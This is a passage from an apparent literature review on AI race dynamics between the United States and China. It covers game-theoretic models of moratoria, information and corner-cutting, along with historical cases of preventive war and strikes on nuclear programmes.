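The paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build one within a decade, objected to being permanently second-class. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

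Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, because the superpowers made concessions to countries that were close to the bomb but not too close. But the historian Dane Swango, whom they cite, denies that the United States had committed itself to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and some studies they cite find that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek weapons. Alliances also mattered, because a country under American protection could more safely do without its own bomb. China has no such protector, so the treaty is weak evidence that it would accept second place in AI in return for older American technology.

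### When each side would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state decides once whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a disaster costs both sides C.

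The larger a rival's chance of winning, the more a state gains by racing. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and W the winner's advantage. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C > 5.2 × W × q − 1,

and pauses even while its rival races if

C > 19.7 × W × q − 1.

If the winner takes all (W = 1), a state pauses when it thinks a disaster would cost more than these amounts:

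| Gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Always pauses | Always pauses | 3.9 | 17.8 |

As the gap grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so the laggard is the obstacle to a moratorium in a lopsided race. In a level race, the obstacle is trust, because each side would pause with its rival at fairly modest levels of fear but would pause alone only if terrified.

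The formulas also show how the prize can change which race is worse. Suppose a disaster would cost twice as much as a safe win is worth (C = 2):

| Gap | Winner takes all (W = 1) | Half the advantage (W = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 0.1 | Both race, with a 15% risk of disaster | Both pause |
| 0.3 | Leader pauses and laggard races, with a 3% risk | Both pause |

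With the smaller prize, only a race between evenly matched rivals can lead to a crisis. With the larger prize, rivals are certain to race if one has a modest lead, while evenly matched rivals could still avoid racing by trusting each other. A very lopsided race is less dangerous than it looks, because a laggard that races has only an 18 per cent chance of winning.

Uncertainty reduces the temptation to race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it works like low decisiveness, because extra speed has less effect on the result. If uncertainty doubles, the thresholds for evenly matched rivals fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

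The preprint argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. It cites expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence that concern has risen, but it doesn't show that any government fears disaster more than it wants to win. Advances that make AI look more dangerous may also make the prize look larger.

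### What the rivals earn along the way

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), examines how the benefits of AI before AGI affect cooperation. Two identical countries choose between careful and hurried development. Suppose building AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, so the prize is 60. If a country hurries while its rival is careful, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 70 per cent, an expected gain of 12. But if either country hurries, both bear an expected loss from the greater risk.

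If that cost is below 12, each country hurries regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither hurried. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the cost is above 12, it is stable for both to develop carefully, but also for both to hurry, so the countries have to coordinate.

AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and AI brings in money and other benefits in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 7, so hurrying alone brings a net gain of 5 when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, an average of nine rounds will pass without it. If being careful earns a country more than 0.56 extra in each of those rounds (5 divided by 9), it has no reason to hurry. If the shared cost were 17, a country would normally be careful, but it would hurry if hurrying alone earned it more than 0.56 extra a round.

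Interim benefits help more if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose each country earns 3 a round if both are careful and 2 if both hurry, while if only one hurries, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. With a shared cost of 7 and choices fixed until AGI arrives, hurrying alone is worth 111 and mutual care 97, so each country has reason to hurry. If the rival retaliates by hurrying from the next round on, breaking the agreement is worth only 84, less than mutual care. Retaliation deters hurrying only if each side can detect that the other has started to hurry, and if AGI is far enough off for the lost earnings to matter.

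The value of ordinary AI can therefore either sustain restraint or undermine it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, that value supports restraint if careful development yields more than an all-out race. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard can get that value only by racing or by receiving it from the leader, so it keeps distant laggards in the race. Countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are always level, so the model can't be used to test whether a gap makes cooperation harder.

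### How much would winning be worth?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that people who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage have in mind:

- weapons and cyberattacks against which other states could not protect themselves;
- defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike;
- explosive economic growth;
- tools that could manipulate a rival's political system.

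Stafford and Trager argue that AI may differ from earlier arms races because, in an intelligence explosion, each advance would add more to a country's power than the last. By contrast, a country's hundredth warship adds less to its power than its first, and once two states can destroy each other, they gain little from more warheads. Stafford and Trager accept that an intelligence explosion is not guaranteed, since improvements may become harder to find.

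Fearon doubts that any such advance would let one state dominate a nuclear power, because a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that can retaliate therefore doesn't need to match its enemy's size. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, and it has kept them despite America's far larger arsenal. By the same reasoning, a country that AGI made enormously rich still couldn't conquer a nuclear power.

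Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker, and a state cares a great deal when it is fighting for its survival.

To overturn this, AGI would have to make possible a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that decoys can hide launchers so well that no computer could track them. Jamming an enemy's command system would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American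 missile defences. Any new weapon also needs factories, testing and trained crews, which gives the rival time to respond.

Fearon allows for some exceptions. If AGI could control the minds of generals and political leaders, no defence would help, though he thinks this fanciful. Better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan, and a one-sided lead in cyberattacks could for a time be a great advantage in a conventional war. He also warns that states might take costly or dangerous steps to restore their ability to retaliate. But he expects the worst effects of AGI to come from terrorists with biological weapons and from propaganda.

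This is a strong argument that neither the United States nor China would be conquered for losing the race. It is weaker for smaller prizes, such as control of Taiwan, and for countries without nuclear weapons. It also relies on the laggard having time to respond, which it might not have if progress were very sudden.

If Fearon is right, a laggard has less reason to attack or gamble out of desperation, and the main danger is that close rivals will cut corners to gain a commercial or military advantage. If he is wrong, the laggard has the most to fear. The prize is also smaller for a state that doubts it could control the system it is building.

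### Why mistaken beliefs matter

A government acts on its estimate of the prize, which may be wrong. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model the gap is 0.1, the loss from a disaster is 2 and the winner's true advantage is 0.5. States that knew this would both pause. If both believed the winner would take all, they would race and run a 15 per cent risk of disaster for a prize half as large as they thought.

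Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Mueller compares a Chinese government facing a decisive loss to Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war.

Beliefs can also prevent an attack. According to Mueller, Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Either belief would make the prize look smaller and give them less reason to attack.

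The two sides may disagree about the prize. A leader that agrees with Fearon that it could not dominate its rival might see no need to reassure the rival. But if the rival expects to be dominated, it may still attack. Talk of total victory makes this more likely. Fearon notes that American policy discussions routinely begin by comparing AGI to the nuclear revolution, and Stafford and Trager warn that describing AI as a ruthless race for global dominance could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

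Fearon, much like Schelling, advises making nuclear forces harder to destroy. This would also reduce what a rival could gain by winning the race.

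## Does it matter whether the rivals know who is ahead?

It matters, but more knowledge does not always make a race safer. Rivals have more reason to cut corners if they learn that they are level, and less if they learn that they are far apart. Knowing whether a rival is still racing usually helps, because neither side can respond to restraint it cannot see. Better knowledge can prevent an attack over a false alarm, but it can also show a government that it has good reason to attack.

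### Learning the size of the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states whose capabilities lie between 0 and some maximum. Performance is still capability minus safety, but the better performer only has a better chance of winning and is not certain to win. A state whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win.

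The model has three versions. In one, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In another, each knows only its own. In the last, both capabilities are public.

When decisiveness is 6, enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44, a state with the maximum capability chooses a safety level of about 0.85 if capabilities are private, because it is probably ahead. If it learns that it is ahead by a full unit, the most a rival could gain by dropping every precaution, it raises its safety to 1. If it learns that its rival is equally capable, it cuts its safety to 0.37.

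The last figure comes from a simple balance. A little more safety helps a level state only if it wins, which happens half the time. It also lowers the chance of winning by m/4 for each unit, and winning is better than losing by s × enmity, where s is the safety both states choose. The best choice is where the two sides balance:

1/2 = (m/4) × s × enmity, which simplifies to s = 2 / (m × enmity).

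If the answer is above 1, both states take every precaution. At an enmity of 0.9, level rivals are completely safe until decisiveness reaches about 2.2.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster when capabilities are drawn at random:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
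| 6 | 65% | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% | 49% | 55% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, for these values, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals, who soon stop cutting corners as decisiveness falls, whereas when they are private, it comes from weak states, which still have reason to gamble because their rival is probably stronger. The threshold would be different for other values of enmity or capability.

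The race is safest in the version of the model where states know nothing, even about their own technology, because each has an even chance of being ahead and cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this version as a lower bound on risk, since real states know something about theirs.

Decisiveness may rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important fission results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they were spending far more to finish sooner. If AI follows the same course, it would be safest to reveal the gap early and most dangerous to reveal a small gap near the end. But nobody has measured how decisive the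 AI race is, so it is unclear which side of the tipping point it is on.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races, including the Cold War missile race. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had.

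Later events do not fit that explanation well. The Americans knew from 1961 that they were far ahead, yet they kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The model also describes building less safely, which is different from building more missiles.

The paper uses Sputnik, the first satellite, as its example of a close race made public. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, it made the programme a priority again, and after a failed test in December it succeeded in January 1958. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, and assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

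The cases show that the model's effects are plausible, but they do not test the model. There is roughly one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, and other differences between the countries could explain what they did. South Africa's rivals, for instance, were not close to having a bomb.

### Noticing that a rival has stopped

States in that model choose their safety level once, so knowing who is ahead cannot help them cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can respond to each other. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and its rival notices that it has stopped only after a random delay.

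In one of their examples, racing raises a firm's profits by 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 per cent. Profits lose 10 per cent of their value for each year a firm has to wait for them, and disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. For each unit of a firm's current annual profit,

- both firms stopping now is worth 10;
- both racing until disaster is worth 1.18;
- stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.74.

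A firm that stops first therefore risks a small loss for a large gain. It comes out ahead if the rival would notice within 15 years on average and then stop too. If noticing takes longer, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so they may both keep racing until disaster, though they could also stop together. If each firm noticed immediately when the other stopped, both would stop at once.

The fifteen-year limit is generous because the technology in the example is so dangerous that stopping is worthwhile even for a small chance that the rival will follow. If disaster took 22 months on average instead of 12, the limit would fall to six years. Real intelligence agencies could probably meet either limit, so slow detection alone seems unlikely to make two reasonable rivals race to disaster.

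The problem is bigger when each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Suppose it takes an average of two years to notice. In the original example, both firms race until disaster if each thinks there is less than a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop together or race until disaster. Above 17 per cent, a firm does better to stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing to stop, and both in fact are, the chance that they never stop is at most about 4 per cent.

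Trust matters more when the danger is lower. If disaster takes an average of 22 months to arrive, the firms race until it happens unless each thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Governments that think AI is only moderately dangerous may therefore find it harder to stop than governments that think it is extremely dangerous.

Faster detection can also make things worse. Suppose that, in the original example, each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival would stop. If each needs more than about 2.3 years to notice what the other has done, the two can stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to race on until it sees the other stop, so neither does. If it takes less than seven months, it is worth stopping first. Slightly better monitoring could therefore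 undo an agreement between rivals, though in this example only if they trust each other very little.

### Progress behind closed doors

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which the leader may pause until safety research or the laggard catches up. If firms delay releasing new systems, one could pretend to hold back while racing in private. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and the rival keeps to that slower pace. Two years of secret racing would then give the firm a lead worth a year of full-speed progress. The rival would start racing once it found out, but could not make up the lost year.

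Suppose that racing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, that profits lose 30 per cent of their value for each year of waiting, and that safety research moves at half speed. The longest delay at which both firms will hold back depends on the yearly risk of disaster when technology is ahead of safety:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay that allows restraint |
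|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint is impossible |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy matters only at intermediate levels of risk, when each firm would hold back if it could see its rival doing the same.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. An outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the delay. This would be harder to arrange between the United States and China, because each government would have to let the other, or a third party both trusted, look inside its most valuable laboratories. That access might also help a laggard steal the leader's work.

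Evenly matched rivals benefit from seeing each other's progress here only because each can respond to the other's restraint with its own. If rivals have no way to respond to each other's capabilities, publishing them could be worse than publishing nothing.

### Hidden arming and false alarms

Knowledge also affects the risk of a preventive strike, particularly when a rival chooses to build up its power. Debs and Monteiro (2014, *Known Unknowns*) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from ordinary economic growth. In their model, peace holds if everyone can see the investment, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from making it.

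If a state can invest in secret, it may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose the rival puts the harm it would suffer from launching a strike at 15, and from letting the other side arm at 100. It should strike if it thinks the chance that the other side is arming is above 15 per cent. If it struck whenever its estimate reached 20 per cent, and its estimates were accurate, four out of five attacks would be on states that were not arming.

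Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, explains that a state with a visible programme holds back because it expects to be attacked. The threat works only if an attack would succeed and the rival would be willing to launch it. American companies are developing AI in the open, and fear of a Chinese attack has not stopped them. They may doubt that China would attack, or that their progress will shift the balance of power enough to provoke it. AI also grows partly through ordinary business, so a government could struggle to tell whether a rival is trying to gain a military advantage or sell more software.

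A rival that can see a programme must still judge how close the programme is to success. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another develop nuclear weapons but sees its progress imperfectly. In the model, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks, unless the two states reach a deal.

Waiting can make sense because the programme might fail on its own. Suppose the observer would lose 15 by attacking and 100 if the weapon were finished, and the programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of stalling for good. If the observer waits a year before attacking, it avoids the loss of 15 if the programme stalls, but loses 100 if the programme succeeds. Waiting is better if the chance of success that year is below about 3.5 per cent, and attacking is better if it is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise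 the finding by saying that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does.

Luck therefore plays a large part in the outcome. A programme may succeed before the observer notices how far it has got, or the observer may go to war to stop one that was years from success. Bas and Coe find that both can happen, and that suspected progress can also cause crises.

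Better intelligence might not solve the problem. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), Bas and Coe warn that improved intelligence, sabotage and better means of attack can all have unintended effects. A policy that discourages one state from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage another.

In another paper, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely when the programme has barely begun or seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, even though the punishment for breaking it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer may refuse an early one. If this applies to AI, the laggard and the leader might not reach an agreement until the leader was close to AGI, when a mistake about its progress would be most dangerous.

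### Is a long period of uncertainty the main danger?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a quick and open race because she thinks the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. During those years, each rival may misjudge what the other can do, what it intends and what would provoke it. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a state that arms to protect itself can make others feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether its weapons are for defence or attack, they assume the worst. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

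Kreps thinks a race could be open without states publishing their code, as long as governments and leading companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Audits of hardware and records of computing power and electricity use could provide some of this information without intrusive inspections. She also expects AGI to help by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, though she accepts that wrong predictions could cause an escalation.

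Kreps's case combines speed with transparency, and the two may not go together. Speed shortens the period of uncertainty, but it also gives governments less time to interpret what they see, and competition gives them more reason for secrecy. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could end up at a disadvantage. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely, even after AGI arrives.

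Experts also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Miles Brundage predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, there may be no long period of uncertainty to shorten, and the corner-cutting he describes is the more urgent problem.

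The objection that matters most for preventive war is that a clearer picture can reveal a reason to strike. In the earlier six-period example, a level side whose chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent gets 285 from war and at most 185 from peace. If its chances will stay the same, peace can be worth up to 335. Now suppose it does not know which will happen, and thinks the chance of a fall is u. The best peace is then worth

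335 − 150 × u,

which is more than 285 as long as u is below one third.

A side that thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the fall is coming will keep the peace. If it learned the truth, it would attack in the one case in four where the fall was coming, so the chance of war would rise from 0 to 25 per cent. A side that thinks the chance is 50 per cent will attack if it stays uncertain, but would attack only half the time if it learned the truth.

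*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of preventive war, supports the first half of this argument. States have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and the study finds that models predict too much war when they assume states know these shifts in advance.

Kreps's advice therefore works best when suspicion is already high enough to make a state consider attacking. When suspicion is low, uncertainty may help keep the peace. If Mazarr is right that neither Washington nor Beijing expects a single decisive moment, but one is coming, reliable news of it could be more dangerous than uncertainty.

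## What do past power shifts and simulated crises show?

Great powers have tended to fight when one was overtaking the other, not simply because they were evenly matched. In races for nuclear weapons, the leader was usually the one that attacked, and it chose targets that could not retaliate strongly. In simulated AI races, by contrast, governments that fell behind sometimes attacked the leader. Neither kind of evidence settles the matter, because the historical cases are few and simulated attacks kill no one.

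### Do equals or unequals fight more?

Political scientists disagreed about whether equal or unequal power makes war less likely long before AI races began. Supporters of a balance of power expect peace between equals because neither can be confident of winning. Supporters of preponderance expect peace when one state is stronger, because the weaker state won't dare attack and the stronger one can get what it wants without fighting.

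A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler made the best-known case against the balance of power in *The War Ledger* (1980). They looked at the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, measured their power by national output, and treated two states as level if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's output. They then checked which pairs had fought a major war:

| Position of the two states | Cases without war | Cases with war |
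|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Level, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Level, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Evenly matched rivals went to war only when one was overtaking the other, and then in half the cases. If five wars were spread at random among these 20 cases, all five would fall in the overtaking group about 1.6 per cent of the time. But Organski and Kugler counted pairs of states, so one world war could appear as several cases. If the five cases came from only two wars, the pattern would arise by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

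Organski and Kugler expected the rising challenger to start the war, because it resents an order that the leader built for its own benefit. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the strongest military power usually starts major wars, attacking preventively because it fears decline. The First World War fits both theories. Germany was a rising challenger relative to Britain, whose economy it had overtaken, but a declining power relative to Russia, whose growth it feared.

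In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), Houweling and Siccama raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's test and ran an improved one that covered all the great powers. They still found that overtaking was a strong predictor of war. In *Escalation to world war* (1992), they studied how one state overtaking another could help bring about a war among many.

These tests depend heavily on the dates assigned to power shifts. Charles Doran, who proposed a rival theory, blames war on "critical points" at which a state's share of power changes course. Houweling and Siccama (1991), in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, point out that Doran later moved several of his critical points, which strengthened the statistical association. Tests based on overtakings have a similar weakness, because the date of an overtaking depends on how one measures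 power.

The record since 1945 suggests that nuclear weapons affect whether power shifts lead to war, although Organski thought they made no difference. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 and, measured by purchasing power, America's in the mid-2010s, and neither event led to war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) cites two facts in favour of the theory that war is more likely when attacking is easier. Major powers have been at peace with one another in the nuclear age, and neighbours fight far more often than distant states. Otherwise, the paper finds mixed support for the theory in the European record, which is a reason for caution about claims that AI will cause war by making attack easier.

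Most statistical tests measure past shifts in power, but a state considering a preventive war cares about future ones. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, estimated how much power was expected to shift and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. This supports the theory of preventive war, although *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests that governments foresee such shifts less clearly than models often assume.

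None of these studies measures anything like a lead in AI. National output usually changes over decades, and a state can look up its rival's figures. A country that is behind in AI might catch up within months without any change in either country's output or army, and it is unclear whether that would count as overtaking.

### Why the division of benefits matters

In Powell's (1996) model in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, war is least likely when two states' shares of benefits, such as territory, markets or influence, match their shares of power, whether or not the states are equally powerful. This contradicts both the view that an even balance of power is most stable and the view that a lopsided one is. A state is dissatisfied if it expects to get more by fighting than it has now.

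In the model, one state proposes changes to the existing division, and the other can accept, refuse or fight. Neither knows exactly how much harm the other would expect from a war. A state facing a dissatisfied rival can make a generous offer that is sure to keep the peace, or a smaller one that might not.

Suppose two states share something worth 100. One has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war but only half the benefits. War would cost it either 5 or 15, so it expects either 75 or 65 from fighting. Its rival, which would lose 10 in a war, doesn't know which, but thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the cost is only 5. An offer of 75 guarantees peace and leaves the rival with 25. An offer of 65 leaves it with 35 if the offer succeeds and with 20 − 10 = 10 if war follows, so

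the smaller offer is worth 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 10 = 28.75.

The rival therefore makes the smaller offer and accepts a 25 per cent risk of war. The same costs give these results for other divisions:

| Chances of winning a war | Division of benefits | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | None |
| 80–20 | 80–20 | None |
| 80–20 | 50–50 | 25% |
| 50–50 | 80–20 | 25% |

Equal states are safe in the first row and at risk in the last, so the balance of power alone doesn't predict war.

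Applied to AI, Powell's result suggests another way a lopsided race could lead to a crisis. If a lead in AI made one country much stronger, it might demand a larger share of whatever the two countries had previously divided. The laggard might then concede too little because it underestimated the leader's willingness to fight. This could happen even if the laggard wasn't desperate and neither side feared a first strike. A close race could be dangerous for a similar reason if a country that had caught up was still bound by rules set when it was weak.

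This theory is hard to test because the benefits two states enjoy are harder to measure than their output or armies. It also assumes that the states' power stays the same while they bargain, so it leaves out the commitment problem.

### When the United States watched its lead shrink

Nuclear weapons races resemble AI races more closely, because governments had to decide what to do while a rival worked on a technology that might change the balance of power.

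The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly. *A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) traces the debate that followed in Washington. The wasting asset was America's nuclear lead. In 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. But Americans expected the Soviet Union to build enough to devastate the United States, and some wanted to fight before it could.

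In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The administration's main strategy paper, NSC 68, rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

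American officials kept considering preventive war after Eisenhower took office. In September 1953, he wondered in a memo to his Secretary of State whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. Eisenhower rejected the suggestion, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

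Trachtenberg shows that the shifting balance still affected American behavior. In 1950 and 1951, officials who thought the United States was not ready for a general war tried to avoid a showdown. By 1953, rearmament had made them more willing to threaten escalation in Korea. An expected shift in power can therefore change how a state behaves in a crisis, even if the state never launches a preventive attack.

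The American position resembles that of the leader about to lose its lead in the earlier six-period example. There, the leader's losses from war would have to exceed 380 of the 600 at stake before its rival's concessions could dissuade it from fighting. The United States may have expected losses that large, especially for its allies in Europe. It may also have expected to live safely with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, in which case it had less to lose from waiting. The example leaves out the moral objection in NSC 68.

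Until 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was the laggard. It responded by spying on the American programme, speeding up its own and keeping a large army in Europe. It had little chance of destroying the American programme by force, so this case does not show what a laggard would do if it had that ability.

### The plans to stop China's bomb

China's nuclear programme raised the question again in the 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the American debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, Kennedy, worried by the prospect of a Chinese bomb, told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners also studied sabotage, air strikes and an attack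 by Taiwanese forces.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month.

China's first nuclear test showed that an American attack on its programme might have failed. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium. If the United States had bombed the plutonium facilities, the programme might well have continued. A government trying to sabotage a rival's AI programme could likewise fail if it misjudged which data centre or research method mattered most.

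In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had already tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

In all three cases the leader had a far larger arsenal, distrusted its rival and seriously considered attacking, but held back. These are probably the best historical comparisons for a race between the United States and China, because each involved two large countries and a possible war that nobody could be sure of keeping small. But three cases without an attack show only that an attack was not almost certain, and the risk could still have been high.

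### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

Some countries did attack other countries' nuclear facilities. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state carried out or seriously considered such an attack on a state without nuclear weapons. They found that an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and very different foreign-policy interests each made this more likely. They also found that states would accept substantial harm to themselves to stop a programme that seemed threatening enough.

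These findings suggest that hostility matters more than the size of the gap. Fuhrmann and Kreps's first and third factors resemble enmity in the models of AI races. France and Britain built nuclear weapons without fear of an American attack, although the United States was as far ahead of them as it was ahead of China.

The main attacks, including later ones, were:

| Years | Attacker | Target | Was the attacker ahead? | Was there already fighting? |
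|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and the Norwegian resistance | German heavy-water production in Norway | Yes, but feared it was behind | Yes |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | Probably not | Yes |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Yes | No |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran | Probably | Yes |
| 1991 | The United States and its allies | Iraq | Yes | Yes |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Yes | No |
| 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iran | Yes | No, until Israel attacked |

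The attacker was usually the stronger side. In each opening attack, a country with nuclear weapons hit one without them. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the leading side is more likely to attack.

The wartime raids on heavy water in Norway come closest to supporting the claim that the side behind in a race will attack. Heavy water was useful for making plutonium, and the Allies attacked because their scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb, though it was in fact behind. But the Allies were already fighting Germany, so the raids added little risk of a wider war. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI in peacetime would be taking a much greater risk.

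Weaker countries have also planned or launched attacks on stronger ones. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egypt planned an air offensive in May 1967 whose targets included Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, but called it off. Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War but missed. Fuhrmann and Kreps study attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so a laggard's attack on a nuclear-armed leader would not appear in their data.

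The record may therefore reflect opportunity more than motive. A leader usually has better aircraft and intelligence than the laggard, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In an AI race between the United States and China, both sides have nuclear weapons and strong cyber forces. The laggard would have means that Egypt and Iraq lacked, but the leader would also have more to fear from attacking.

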